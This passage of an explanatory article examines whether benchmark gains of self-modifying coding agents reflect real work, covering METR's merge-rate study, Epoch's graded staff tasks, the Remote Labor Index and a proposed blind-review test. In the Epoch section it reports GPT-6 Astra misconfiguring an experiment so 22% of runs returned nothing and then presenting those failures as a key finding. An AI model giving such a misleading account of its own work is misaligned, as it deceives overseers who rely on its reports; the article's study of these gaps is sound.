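METR doesn't take the result as evidence of a fundamental limit. The agents had one attempt, while human developers can revise their work after a reviewer comments. Many of the style complaints would probably be easy to fix in a second round. The newest of these agents are also about a year old. METR saw signs that the merge rate was improving more slowly than the benchmark score, but this finding is weaker.

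The study matters for self-modifying agents because the share of passing patches that maintainers would merge may change as the agents modify themselves. If that share stayed at half, a rise from 20% to 50% on the benchmark would be a rise from 10% to 25% in mergeable patches. But a loop that selects on tests can accept an edit that makes patches longer and messier as long as a few more of them pass, which could lower the share. The share could also rise, since better editing tools might produce smaller, cleaner patches. Nobody has measured whether it rises or falls.

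### Work graded by people

Real projects also require larger changes than fixing a single bug. In SWE-EVO, agents must make the changes for a whole software release, which touch 21 files on average. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-5 with the OpenHands harness solved 21% of these tasks, compared with 65% of SWE-bench Verified. The gap is mostly due to the harder tasks, but a self-improvement loop that uses only short repairs provides no feedback on planning a change across many files.

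Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In the October 2026 round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Graders scored the results with the rubric Epoch would apply to an employee, and the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of it on average.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 65% is still a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results. The models tended to meet the easier requirements. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The experiment would have passed a check that only confirmed it ran and produced a report.

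In November, Epoch tested six newer models, and none met the employee standard on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Yet, as Zvi also notes in the newsletter *AI #195*, the two models match on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In October, GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index and level with it on the graded work.

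Two or three tasks could account for the whole 17-point gap, because with about a dozen tasks, a task that one model completes perfectly and the other fails completely is worth 8 or 9 points. Epoch's staff also wrote the rubrics for their own kind of work, and another employer might rank the models differently. But even a much smaller gap would be a problem for a loop that uses a benchmark to choose between two versions of an agent, because those versions usually differ far less than models from two companies do.

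The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers the Remote Labor Index, a harder test made up of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. When the index came out, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, the rate was 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

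That is a sixfold increase on work that no test suite can grade, which counts against the idea that AI progress is mostly benchmark overfitting. It is weak evidence about harnesses, though, because the Center also gave the newer models stronger harnesses, so the increase could come from either the models or the harnesses.

### What a direct test would need

METR, Epoch and the Center for AI Safety all tested ordinary models and agents, not agents that had modified themselves. Their results show that benchmark scores can be a poor guide to real work, but they don't show whether self-modification makes the scores a worse guide. AlphaEvolve has some evidence from production, such as Google's fleet-wide measurements of its scheduler, but there is no equivalent for self-modifying agents.

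A small first step could use existing material. Sphinx is one of METR's three projects and supplied 25 of the 200 SWE-bench tasks in the Darwin Gödel Machine's search. A Sphinx maintainer could review the starting and evolved agents' patches for those tasks without knowing which agent wrote which. The review could show whether a maintainer would accept the patches behind the evolved agent's extra passes, but not whether the gain carries over to other tasks, because the loop had selected on these.

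A proper test would require a new study in which researchers freeze the starting agent and the evolved one, run both on the same model, and give them real requests that arrived after the search ended and after the model's training cutoff. Maintainers would review the patches blind, mixed with human-written ones, and each agent could respond to their comments. The study should cover several independently evolved agents, because a single one may be the result of a lucky run.

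Such a test is feasible. Suppose the evolved agent raises the merge rate from 20% to 30%, and maintainers would merge only one of the two agents' patches on 20% of requests. Researchers would then need about 150 requests, or 300 patches, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. METR's four maintainers reviewed almost exactly that many patches, although each additional evolved agent would add another 150 patches.

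Cost belongs in the comparison as well. Zhou and colleagues spread the cost of the search over the number of times people use the result:

cost per use = cost of the search ÷ number of uses + cost of running the agent once

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents cost about $6 per SWE-bench task to run. Its search cost $22,000, which adds $22 per task over 1,000 tasks, or 22 cents per task over 100,000. A large company might run 100,000 tasks before a new model made the evolved harness obsolete, but a small team almost certainly wouldn't.
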